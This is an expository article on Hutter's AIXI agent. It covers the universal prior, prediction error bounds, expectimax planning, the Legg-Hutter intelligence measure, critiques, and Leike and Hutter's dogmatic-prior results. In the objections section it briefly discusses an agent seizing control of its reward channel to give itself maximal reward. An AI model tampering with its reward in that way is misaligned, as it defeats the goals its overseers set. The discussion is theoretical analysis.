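# The AIXI model of general intelligence and its extensions

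## Histories, environments and the universal prior

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns to act well in a world it does not know. Marcus Hutter introduced it in a 2000 paper and developed it in a 2005 book. It combines sequential decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities of events are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in the 1960s, which supplies those probabilities when they are unknown. A textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) gives a modern treatment. No computer can run AIXI, because the definition places no limit on computing time, but theorists still use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes it as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence.

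### The loop of action and percept

At each step $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and a reward. The reward $r_t$ is a number, here between 0 and 1, that measures how well the agent is doing. The history $h_t = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before the agent chooses $a_t$.

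A policy $\pi$ maps the history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ of the next percept, given the history and the latest action. The percept may depend on anything that came before it, but not on future actions.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape and reads its percepts from another. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. AIXI is therefore a dualistic agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Several later extensions start by dropping this assumption.

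The value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of the rewards still to come. An endless sum may have no finite total, so the definition has to limit it somehow. With a horizon, the agent counts rewards up to some step $m$ and ignores the rest:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h_t\right)$$

The expectation runs over the percepts that $\nu$ may produce while $\pi$ picks the actions. With discounting, the sum goes on forever but later rewards count for less. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the common geometric form, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

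$$V_\nu^\pi(h_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h_t\right)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the total to keep it between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cover both cases by giving each step its own non-negative weight and requiring the weights to have a finite sum. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the weight is 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards.

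The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how far ahead it counts rewards. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the only reward is a 1 at the end of each game the agent wins. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play very bad chess, since almost no move brings an immediate reward. With a horizon much longer than a game, the agent tries to win as many games as it can in as little time as possible.

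### Why the whole history

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents of this kind, usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest percept and action. One percept therefore serves as a complete state of the world. Leike (2016) gives a counterexample in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, where a shopper in a supermarket has to remember what is missing at home because nothing on the shelves will show it.

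Hutter's theory treats the entire history as the state. It therefore doesn't need to assume that the agent can see everything relevant or that the rules of the world stay the same over time, and it includes Markov decision processes as a special case. However, no state ever recurs, because the history grows with every step. Typical algorithms for Markov decision processes rely on visiting each state many times. An agent that works with whole histories cannot learn by keeping a tally for each state, so it has to consider general rules that could have produced the history and assess how well each one fits.

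### Weighing environments against each other

Suppose the agent has a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments: the class may be infinite, but one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate $\nu$ starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ greater than zero, and the weights sum to 1. The agent predicts with the mixture $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi, from which AIXI takes the end of its name), which averages the predictions of all candidates by their current weights:

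$$\xi(e_t \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_t)\, \nu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old weights into new ones, the posterior weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{t+1}) = w(\nu \mid h_t)\, \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)}$$

A candidate gains weight when it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. For example, a lever might pay out every time in environment A and half the time, at random, in environment B. If A starts with weight 0.2 and B with 0.8, the mixture gives a payout the probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the lever pays, A's weight rises to 0.2/0.6, or one third. A second payout raises it to one half, and after ten in a row it is above 0.99. A single failure to pay would reduce it to zero permanently.

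Only percepts change the weights. The formula conditions on the agent's actions, so the agent learns nothing about which environment it is in from the mere fact that it pulled the lever. An environment that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the agent observes, which is a strong reason to include every plausible environment in the class.

The mixture is formally an environment, so a policy has a value in it, as in any other environment. AIXI is the agent that maximises value in one very large mixture, which is defined by the environments it includes and the weight given to each.

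### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff proposed admitting every hypothesis that a computer program can express and weighting each one by the length of its program. The programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine, which can simulate every other Turing machine when given a suitable program, much as an ordinary computer can run any software. Because programs are finite strings of bits, the class of hypotheses is countable.

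Program length also gives a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million random coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near one million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string, but a search can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

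In Solomonoff's prior a program of length $\ell$ has the weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the probability that $\ell$ flips of a fair coin spell out exactly that program. Each further bit halves the weight, so a program of 110 bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one with 100 bits. For an agent, the relevant programs read actions and write percepts. The universal prior gives a sequence of percepts, under a given sequence of actions, the total weight of all programs $q$ that would have produced it:

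$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_t \mid a_1 \dots a_t) = \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \dots a_t) = e_1 \dots e_t} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, finds two old maxims in this construction. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and the sum includes every program that fits the history. Ockham's maxim is to prefer the simplest hypothesis, and the sum gives the shortest programs the most weight.

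The prior also handles chance, even though each program in the sum is deterministic. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives an equivalent form, a mixture over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Each environment $\nu$ has the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. A fair die is simple in this sense because a few bits specify its probabilities, although no short program prints the actual throws.

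### Why some probability goes missing

Unlike ordinary probabilities, the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, because some programs print a few symbols and then stop, or run forever without printing any more. Suppose the programs that reproduce the history so far have a total weight of 0.010. Of this, 0.005 belongs to programs that print a 1 next, 0.003 to programs that print a 0, and 0.002 to programs that never print again. The next symbol is then 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to neither.

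A probability assignment of this kind is a semimeasure, meaning that the probability of a string is at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol continuations. For a probability measure, the two are equal. Removing the silent programs from the sum would require deciding whether each program will print another symbol, which no algorithm can do for every program. Leike describes the usual solution, Solomonoff normalisation, which scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1 and keeps their ratio, so that 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. However, Leike and Hutter note that a program can approximate Solomonoff's original prior from below, but not the normalised one. Some researchers don't normalise, and instead interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies.

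### Convergence to the truth

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and suppose it belongs to the class. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $w(\mu)\,\mu$. For every possible history, therefore,

$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_t \mid a_1 \dots a_t) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\, \mu(e_1 \dots e_t \mid a_1 \dots a_t)$$

The mixture has a property called dominance, which means that its probability for any history is at least a fixed positive fraction of the true probability. This fraction stays the same however long the history grows.

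David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this is enough for learning. In the form that Meulemans and colleagues use, the theorem says that under any fixed policy, with probability 1, the largest gap between the probabilities that the mixture and the true environment assign to any future event shrinks to zero. This includes events that concern the whole infinite future. Leike illustrates this with the puzzle of the black ravens. If all ravens are black, a predictor that dominates the truth assigns that fact a probability approaching 1, although it has only ever seen finitely many ravens. The theorem holds even if the environment is not stationary or mistakes in it are permanent. It requires only that the prior give positive weight to the true environment, a "grain of truth", but this condition becomes hard to meet once the environment contains other agents of the same kind.

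Dominance also limits the total error. It implies that the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a history and the mixture's never exceeds $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. This logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the history's single steps, and the expected value of each step's term is the relative entropy, a measure of disagreement that is never negative. The expected disagreements, summed over an infinite future, are therefore at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ under the universal prior. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts that Solomonoff gave the first bound of this type 14 years after his theory. For binary sequences, this bound limits the expected sum of squared differences between his predictions and the true probabilities to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, give or take a constant.

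A deterministic environment whose shortest program has 100 bits has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, less than one part in $10^{30}$. Suppose the agent always predicts the percept that is most probable under the mixture. Whenever it is wrong, the percept that occurred had a probability of at most one half, so the probability that the mixture assigns to the whole history falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never fall below $2^{-100}$, so the agent makes at most 100 wrong predictions. This is Leike's argument for deterministic sequences, and it improves on his general bound, which allows about 139 errors.

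*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a related inequality for one minus the mixture's probability for the correct next symbol. Added up over all steps, this quantity is at most $100 \ln 2$, about 69.3, so the correct symbol can have a probability below 90 percent at most 693 times. Solomonoff's sum of squared differences stays below about 34.7.

None of these figures determines when the errors happen. An environment that follows one rule for a trillion steps and then switches to another takes only a few more bits to describe than one that never switches, because "a trillion" has a short description. The predictor may make one of its last mistakes at the switch. Leike notes that the probability of the correct symbol can approach 1 more slowly than any computable function.

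If the environment involves chance, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities goes on making errors, and the comparison has to be with that informed predictor. For sequence prediction without actions, Hutter bounds the expected number of extra errors by

$$2K(\mu)\ln 2 + 2\sqrt{E\,K(\mu)\ln 2}$$

where $E$ is the expected number of errors of the informed predictor. With a complexity of 100 bits and $E$ at 10,000, the universal predictor makes at most about 1,800 errors more, or 18 percent. At a million the excess is at most about 16,800, which is less than 2 percent.

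These numbers depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. The constant doesn't matter in the long run, but if the translation takes 1,000 bits, the guarantee for the 100-bit environment weakens from 100 errors to 1,100. Leike concludes that every finite-time guarantee must depend on the machine.

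Every predictor also fails on some sequence. One can build such a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, so that the errors never end. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and therefore a predictor that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable. The sequence built this way against Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, because a computable one would contradict the theorem.

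The most important restriction for an agent is that the convergence theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions it actually takes. If the agent never opens a certain door, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its beliefs about the room behind it will ever be corrected. Hutter remarks that actions are "pure spectators" in the proof that predictions converge. But actions do affect how much reward the agent collects, and he shows that no agent that acts can have a guarantee on reward as general as the bound on prediction errors.

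## How AIXI chooses an action

For any sequence of actions, the universal prior gives a probability to each sequence of percepts that might follow. AIXI combines these probabilities with the rewards at stake and picks the action with the highest expected total. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left(r_t + \dots + r_m\right) \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

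Here $\arg\max$ stands for the action that makes the expression to its right as large as possible. The line is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the programs.

### The formula from the inside out

The last sum is the universal prior's weight for one complete life of the agent, meaning the history so far plus one possible continuation up to step $m$. The forum post *intuitive explanation of aixi* specifies that a program is included in the sum if its output begins with the percepts of that life, even if it prints more afterwards.

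Every such life starts with the percepts that the agent has already received, so the sum excludes any program that would have produced different ones. Excluding these programs has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule, except that the formula doesn't divide by the total weight of the remaining programs. Hutter points out that this divisor is the same for every action, so omitting it doesn't change which action is best.

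The rewards of the continuation, $r_t + \dots + r_m$, appear to the left of the programs. The formula omits past rewards because no action can change them. It multiplies the remaining rewards by the weight of the matching programs, so each continuation counts in proportion to its probability.

The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from the end of the agent's life. At step $m$, the agent averages the reward over the possible percepts for each action and keeps the best average. That number is the value of having reached step $m$ with that particular history. One step earlier, the agent adds this value to the immediate reward, averages again and keeps the best action again. As a recursion, with $V^*$ for the highest achievable value and $\xi$ for the mixture,

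$$V^*(h_t) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)\left(r_t + V^*(h_{t+1})\right)$$

and $V^*$ is zero after step $m$. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* (2018), build the same recursion from the other end. An agent with one step to live needs only the expected reward of each action. An agent with more steps adds, for each possible percept, the reward it can still expect after it.

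Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax search. It resembles the minimax search of classical chess programs, but it averages over the opponent's possible replies, weighted by their probability, instead of assuming the most damaging one. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), shows that an agent that knows it faces a minimax player will itself play the minimax strategy. AIXI doesn't know this at the start and has to learn the rules of the game and the opponent's habits from the history.

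The order of the operations matters because it settles what each action may depend on. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ stands inside the sum over $e_t$, so the agent may choose its next action in the light of the percept it is about to receive. It therefore compares whole policies, with a response ready for every percept, even though it outputs a single action. Hutter also gives the formula in a form that makes this explicit:

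$$\arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h_t} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V_q^\pi(h_t)$$

where $V_q^\pi(h_t)$ is the total reward from step $t$ to $m$ when policy $\pi$ meets program $q$. He proves that both forms produce the same actions.

The formula determines everything the agent does once finite sets of actions and percepts, a lifetime and a universal machine are chosen. Hutter therefore calls the theory complete, in contrast to Bayesian statistics in general, which leaves the prior open. The choice of universal machine matters more than it seems to.

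### Two environments, two actions

As an example of the formula, suppose only two programs are consistent with the history, and the agent can choose between actions a and b. Environment 1, a program of 2 bits, gives a reward of 0.5 for a and 0 for b. Environment 2, a program of 3 bits, gives a reward of 0.5 for a and 1 for b. The weights are $2^{-2} = 1/4$ and $2^{-3} = 1/8$, which normalize to 2/3 and 1/3.

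With one step left, action a gives a reward of 0.5 in either environment. Action b gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is about 0.33 and the agent picks a.

With two steps left, the agent can use what it learns from the first. If it takes a, it receives 0.5 in either environment. This percept fits both programs equally well, so the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and the best last action is a again, for a total of 1. If it takes b, it learns from the reward which environment it is in. With probability 2/3 the reward is 0, which rules out Environment 2, and the agent takes a at the last step for a total of 0.5. With probability 1/3 the reward is 1, which rules out Environment 1, and the agent takes b again for a total of 2. The expected total is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 1$, the same as for a. Hutter suggests breaking such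 ties by taking the first option in alphabetical order, which here is a.

With three steps left, the balance tips. Starting with a leads to 0.5 plus the two-step value of 1, or 1.5. Starting with b leads to 0 and then two rewards of 0.5 in Environment 1, and to three rewards of 1 in Environment 2, so the expected total is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1.67$. The agent tries b. The same numbers appear when one compares whole policies:

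| Policy for three steps | Total in Environment 1 | Total in Environment 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always b | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| b first, then b again if it paid, otherwise a | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |

An agent that had to commit to a fixed list of three actions would choose a each time, because no list that contains b averages more than 1.5. Trying b is worthwhile only because the agent can react to the result. An agent that knew in advance which environment it was in would average $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 2$. AIXI averages only 1.67 because it has to find out which environment it is in.

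### Exploration as a result of planning

AIXI accepts a lower immediate reward for the first b, 0.33 against 0.5, because the recursion already includes the better choices that the resulting information will make possible. The formula has no separate term for curiosity or information. Many learning algorithms need a separate mechanism for exploration. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a simple learner that keeps statistics on past rewards and takes a random action 10 percent of the time. In the example, such a learner might keep testing b long after b had failed. AIXI tests b once, since one percept settles the question, and never chooses it again in Environment 1.

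The percept moves the weight of Environment 2 from 1/3 to 1 if the first b gives a reward, and to 0 if it doesn't. The expected weight after the percept is still 1/3, because the agent can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. The gain comes entirely from the agent being able to act differently in the two cases.

The value of exploring depends on how many steps are left. With $n$ steps to go, trying b first has an expected total reward of $(2n-1)/3$, and always taking a has one of $n/2$. The two are equal at $n = 2$, and at $n = 100$ they are 66.3 and 50. With more than two steps left, each step that the agent delays trying b lowers its expected total reward by 1/6. If the agent instead acts forever and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, it tries b when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Legg and Hutter describe $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon of a discounting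 agent, which at $\gamma = 0.5$ is also two steps.

Whether the agent tries b also depends on the prior. Suppose the program for Environment 2 had 12 bits instead of 3. Its weight would be 1/1025, and the agent would try b only with more than 1,024 steps left. In general, the agent needs more than $2^k$ steps left, where $k$ is the number of bits by which the program for Environment 2 is longer than the program for Environment 1. AIXI therefore explores only as much as its prior justifies, which may be too little to discover the true environment. In his 2012 survey, Hutter lists whether AIXI would need an extra reward for curiosity among the largely unexplored questions.

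### A measure of intelligence

Hutter has claimed since the 2000 paper that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. For this claim to have meaning, he needs a way to compare agents. In that paper, he describes intelligence as a matter of degree, on a scale from crystals through viruses, plants and apes to humans and perhaps beyond. He argues that the most one can expect of a theory is an ordering of systems by intelligence. If the ordering has a largest element, it is the most intelligent system that could exist.

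The ordering he proposes calls one policy at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the mixture $\xi$ is at least as high after every possible history. Legg and Hutter later turned this idea into a single number. They began with definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

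$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in E} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon) is a sum over a class $E$ of computable environments. Each term is the policy's value in one environment multiplied by that environment's weight in the universal prior. An agent scores highly if it collects a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

Legg and Hutter wanted to count reward without favouring a particular time scale. Geometric discounting would fix how far ahead the agent should look, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also considered dividing the reward at step $i$ by $i^2$, which makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. They instead allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so each environment determines how its reward is spread over time.

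The environments can't all have equal weight, because a uniform average over infinitely many of them doesn't exist. Legg and Hutter appeal to Ockham's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but examiners would mark that answer wrong. Since people treat the preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence, the measure should reward it on average.

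This can't guarantee success in every case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth round any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner shoots him. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. They conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, regardless of the outcome.

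An environment's complexity is separate from how difficult it is to do well in. An extremely complex environment may give the maximum reward for any behaviour at all, which makes it trivial to do well in. The weights depend on the environment's complexity because the agent must take complexity into account when it compares hypotheses. The difficulty of finding a good policy affects only the values.

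Legg and Hutter test the measure against intuition by ranking a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. The simple learner with its table of rewards beats both. But it fails in an environment that gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, where a learner that remembers its last two actions succeeds.

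Both learners fail on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward immediately. Climbing brings none, but sliding down on the next step brings more than five times the reward of resting for both steps. A learner that looks two steps ahead therefore climbs. In general, each extension of memory or foresight raises the score, and AIXI extends both as far as possible.

### In what sense AIXI scores highest

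Before the first step, a policy's value in a mixture of environments equals the weighted average of its values in those environments. This average is the measure $\Upsilon$, apart from a constant factor. AIXI's policy maximises value in the mixture, so it also maximises $\Upsilon$, as long as AIXI and the measure use the same environments, weights and way of counting reward.

Suppose the environments in the two-environment example have complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and the rewards are divided by 3 so that no total exceeds 1. Always taking a then scores $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.5 = 0.188$, and always taking b scores 0.125. The AIXI formula selects the policy that starts with b and adapts, because its score of 0.208 is the highest possible.

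This result is true by construction, so it is not independent evidence for AIXI. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes the measure as a variant of Hutter's ordering, which he had designed to reflect the equations of AIXI. An agent will always come first on a scale that consists of its own objective, and the mathematics does not establish whether that scale measures intelligence.

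Hutter writes that proving his ordering reliable would also prove AIXI universally optimal. He believes the ordering is reliable but has no proof. He compares this to the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The usual Bayesian solution puts a uniform prior on each chance and maximises the expected total payout. Statisticians widely call that solution optimal, although it is optimal only relative to the prior. Hutter suggests that AIXI may be regarded as optimal by construction in the same sense.

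The case for the measure rests on the claim that intelligence is the pursuit of goals in general. Hutter argues that most if not all known facets of intelligence can be expressed as maximising some utility. Legg and Hutter add that reasoning, planning and abstract thought help an agent reach its goals, so an agent that lacked one of them would lose reward in some environment. They therefore don't need to list these abilities in their definition, which also covers abilities that humans don't have.

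AIXI's formula includes planning and learning. Hutter expects logic and creativity, which are not part of the formula, to emerge because they help AIXI collect reward, but he acknowledges that most claims of this kind are still unproven. Even for prediction, which the whole theory is based on, he reports only weak results showing that AIXI predicts well when it is rewarded for correct predictions.

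### Objections and replies

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the informal definition as similar to many others that relate intelligence to performance in decision making, but disputes the formal definition's weights and rejects Ockham's razor as a motivation for it. The choice of weights affects which agents rank higher. In the example, always taking *a* beats always taking *b* by 1.5 to 1, but would lose by 1.5 to 2 if the two weights were exchanged.

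Legg and Hutter can't easily switch to a neutral weighting, because they need an unequal one to answer another critic, Edmonds, who argued that the "No Free Lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Under this theorem, no method of optimisation beats any other when one averages uniformly over all problems. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that their average isn't uniform, but this means their measure can distinguish between agents only because it gives simple worlds more weight.

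Other critics argue that intelligence should not be measured by behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a huge table. John Searle imagined a man who produces fluent Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter accept that such systems could score highly and don't see this as a problem. They argue that their measure already includes understanding if it affects performance in some well-defined environment, and that otherwise it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same of consciousness and emotion. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean an inner quality will find this unsatisfying, but their disagreement with Legg and Hutter is about the definition of the word.

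Leaving out efficiency is harder to justify. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition AIXI would not be intelligent, because it has unlimited computing time. Legg and Hutter answer that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The comparison shows that people don't judge intelligence by ability relative to resources, but not that an agent with unlimited resources is a good model for agents with limited ones.

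The objection to reward is that a single number supplied from outside leaves out where goals come from. Legg and Hutter partly agree. They write that reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as with the pain of touching something hot. But if a perfect agent had complete control over its reward, it could give itself the maximum forever, and the framework would become meaningless.

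They regard a model with an agent, an environment and a separate goal system as more accurate, but fold the goal system into the environment for simplicity. They defend using a reward on practical grounds. It is the simplest way to convey a goal to an agent that may not understand language, and it is how people train animals. An agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence.

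The simplification assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its reward channel. This assumption is harmless in chess, but much less so when the agent can act on the mechanism that produces its rewards.

Critics make a similar complaint about the restriction to computable environments, since the real universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known physical law is incomputable in the relevant sense. To be computable in this sense, a law only has to let a program calculate the probabilities of future events. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer could compute anything they can, given enough time. If physicists did discover an incomputable process, one could rebuild the measure on a stronger model of computation, and computable approximations would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

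This answer works well for physics, but it doesn't cover a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that includes it may fall outside the class that the agent and the measure both average over.

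## When the prior forbids exploration

In the example with two environments, AIXI tries action b whenever it has more than two steps left, because it loses only one reward of 0.5 if the attempt fails. The calculation changes if one attempt might do permanent damage. Suppose a third program, Environment 3, also fits the history. In it, action a gives a reward of 0.5 until the agent tries b, and from that step on every action gives 0. Let this environment have weight $q$, while the other two share the rest in the old ratio of 2/3 to 1/3.

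Always taking a still yields a total reward of 1.5 over three steps, since it gives a reward of 0.5 per step in all three environments. Trying b first yields a total of 0 in Environment 3, so its expected total falls from 5/3 to $(1-q) \times 5/3$. The two plans are equally good at $q = 0.1$, and for larger $q$ the agent stays with a.

A longer lifetime can make b worth trying, but only if $q$ is below 1/4. With $n$ steps left, trying b first is worth $(1-q)(2n-1)/3$ and always taking a is worth $n/2$. For large $n$, the first value approaches $(1-q) \times 2n/3$, which exceeds $n/2$ only when $q < 1/4$.

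The agent also never switches to another action. Action a yields a reward of 0.5 in every environment, so taking it never changes the weights. If Environment 2 is the true one, the agent forgoes half the available reward forever, even though it correctly predicts every percept it receives.

In the original example, the programs for Environments 1 and 2 had 2 and 3 bits. The length of the third program then determines what AIXI does:

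| Program for Environment 3 | Weight $q$ | When AIXI tries b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/4 | never |
| 4 bits | 1/7 | with more than 4 steps left |
| 5 bits | 1/13 | with more than 2 steps left |

A single bit decides whether the agent ever explores, and program lengths depend on the universal machine.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strong this effect can be when the machine is badly chosen. It proves that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above $\varepsilon$. The paper calls $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI conform to $\pi$ as if to an ideology.

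The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. At the first deviation, $\nu$ switches to a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Because $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class of environments. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior is still universal, since it gives every environment in the class a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components assign the same probability to every percept, so percepts never shift weight between them, and the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.

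By assumption, following $\pi$ is always worth more than $\varepsilon$. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, which has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The expected value of deviating is therefore less than $\varepsilon$, so AIXI follows $\pi$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this holds as long as the expected value of following $\pi$ is more than one percent of the maximum reward.

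The policy can be poor. In an example from Leike and Hutter, a prediction task gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy does worse than random guessing. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the policy of AIXI under some universal prior. An agent with a horizon of one step avoids this problem in the prediction task, because a threat about later rewards has no effect on it.

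A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal for AIXI. For a lifetime of $m$ steps with two possible actions, Leike and Hutter build a machine whose programs all begin with $m$ extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine flips one of the agent's actions before passing it on. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of outcomes.

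A change of machine matters far less for prediction. Running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the bound on errors for a deterministic sequence rises by 7. The predictor sees the next symbol after each guess, so a false hypothesis soon loses weight. But AIXI's false belief is about what would happen if it deviated from $\pi$, and it could test that only by deviating.

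### Optimality that depends on the machine

The dogmatic prior undermines the claim that AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure. That claim holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose AIXI's first action in some environment leads to hell, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A universal mixture can give this environment a weight of 0.99. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Under a suitable mixture, even the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

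Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on the weights, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments, which makes it trivial.

If the class contained only Environments 1 and 2, always taking b over three steps would not be Pareto optimal. Switching to a after a failure earns a total reward of 1 instead of 0 in Environment 1, and the same 3 in Environment 2. Switching no longer Pareto dominates always taking b if the class also includes an environment where the first b gives no reward, and after that b always gives 1 and a always gives 0. Always taking b earns more in that environment.

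The general proof works the same way. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ appears to beat $\pi$ in every environment. The two policies must first choose different actions at some history. An environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise, favours $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call this a buddy environment. It is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action.

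Hutter's stricter criterion, balanced Pareto optimality, weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. Leike notes that a policy meets this criterion exactly when it has the maximal Legg-Hutter score, so the criterion depends on the choice of universal Turing machine just as the score does.

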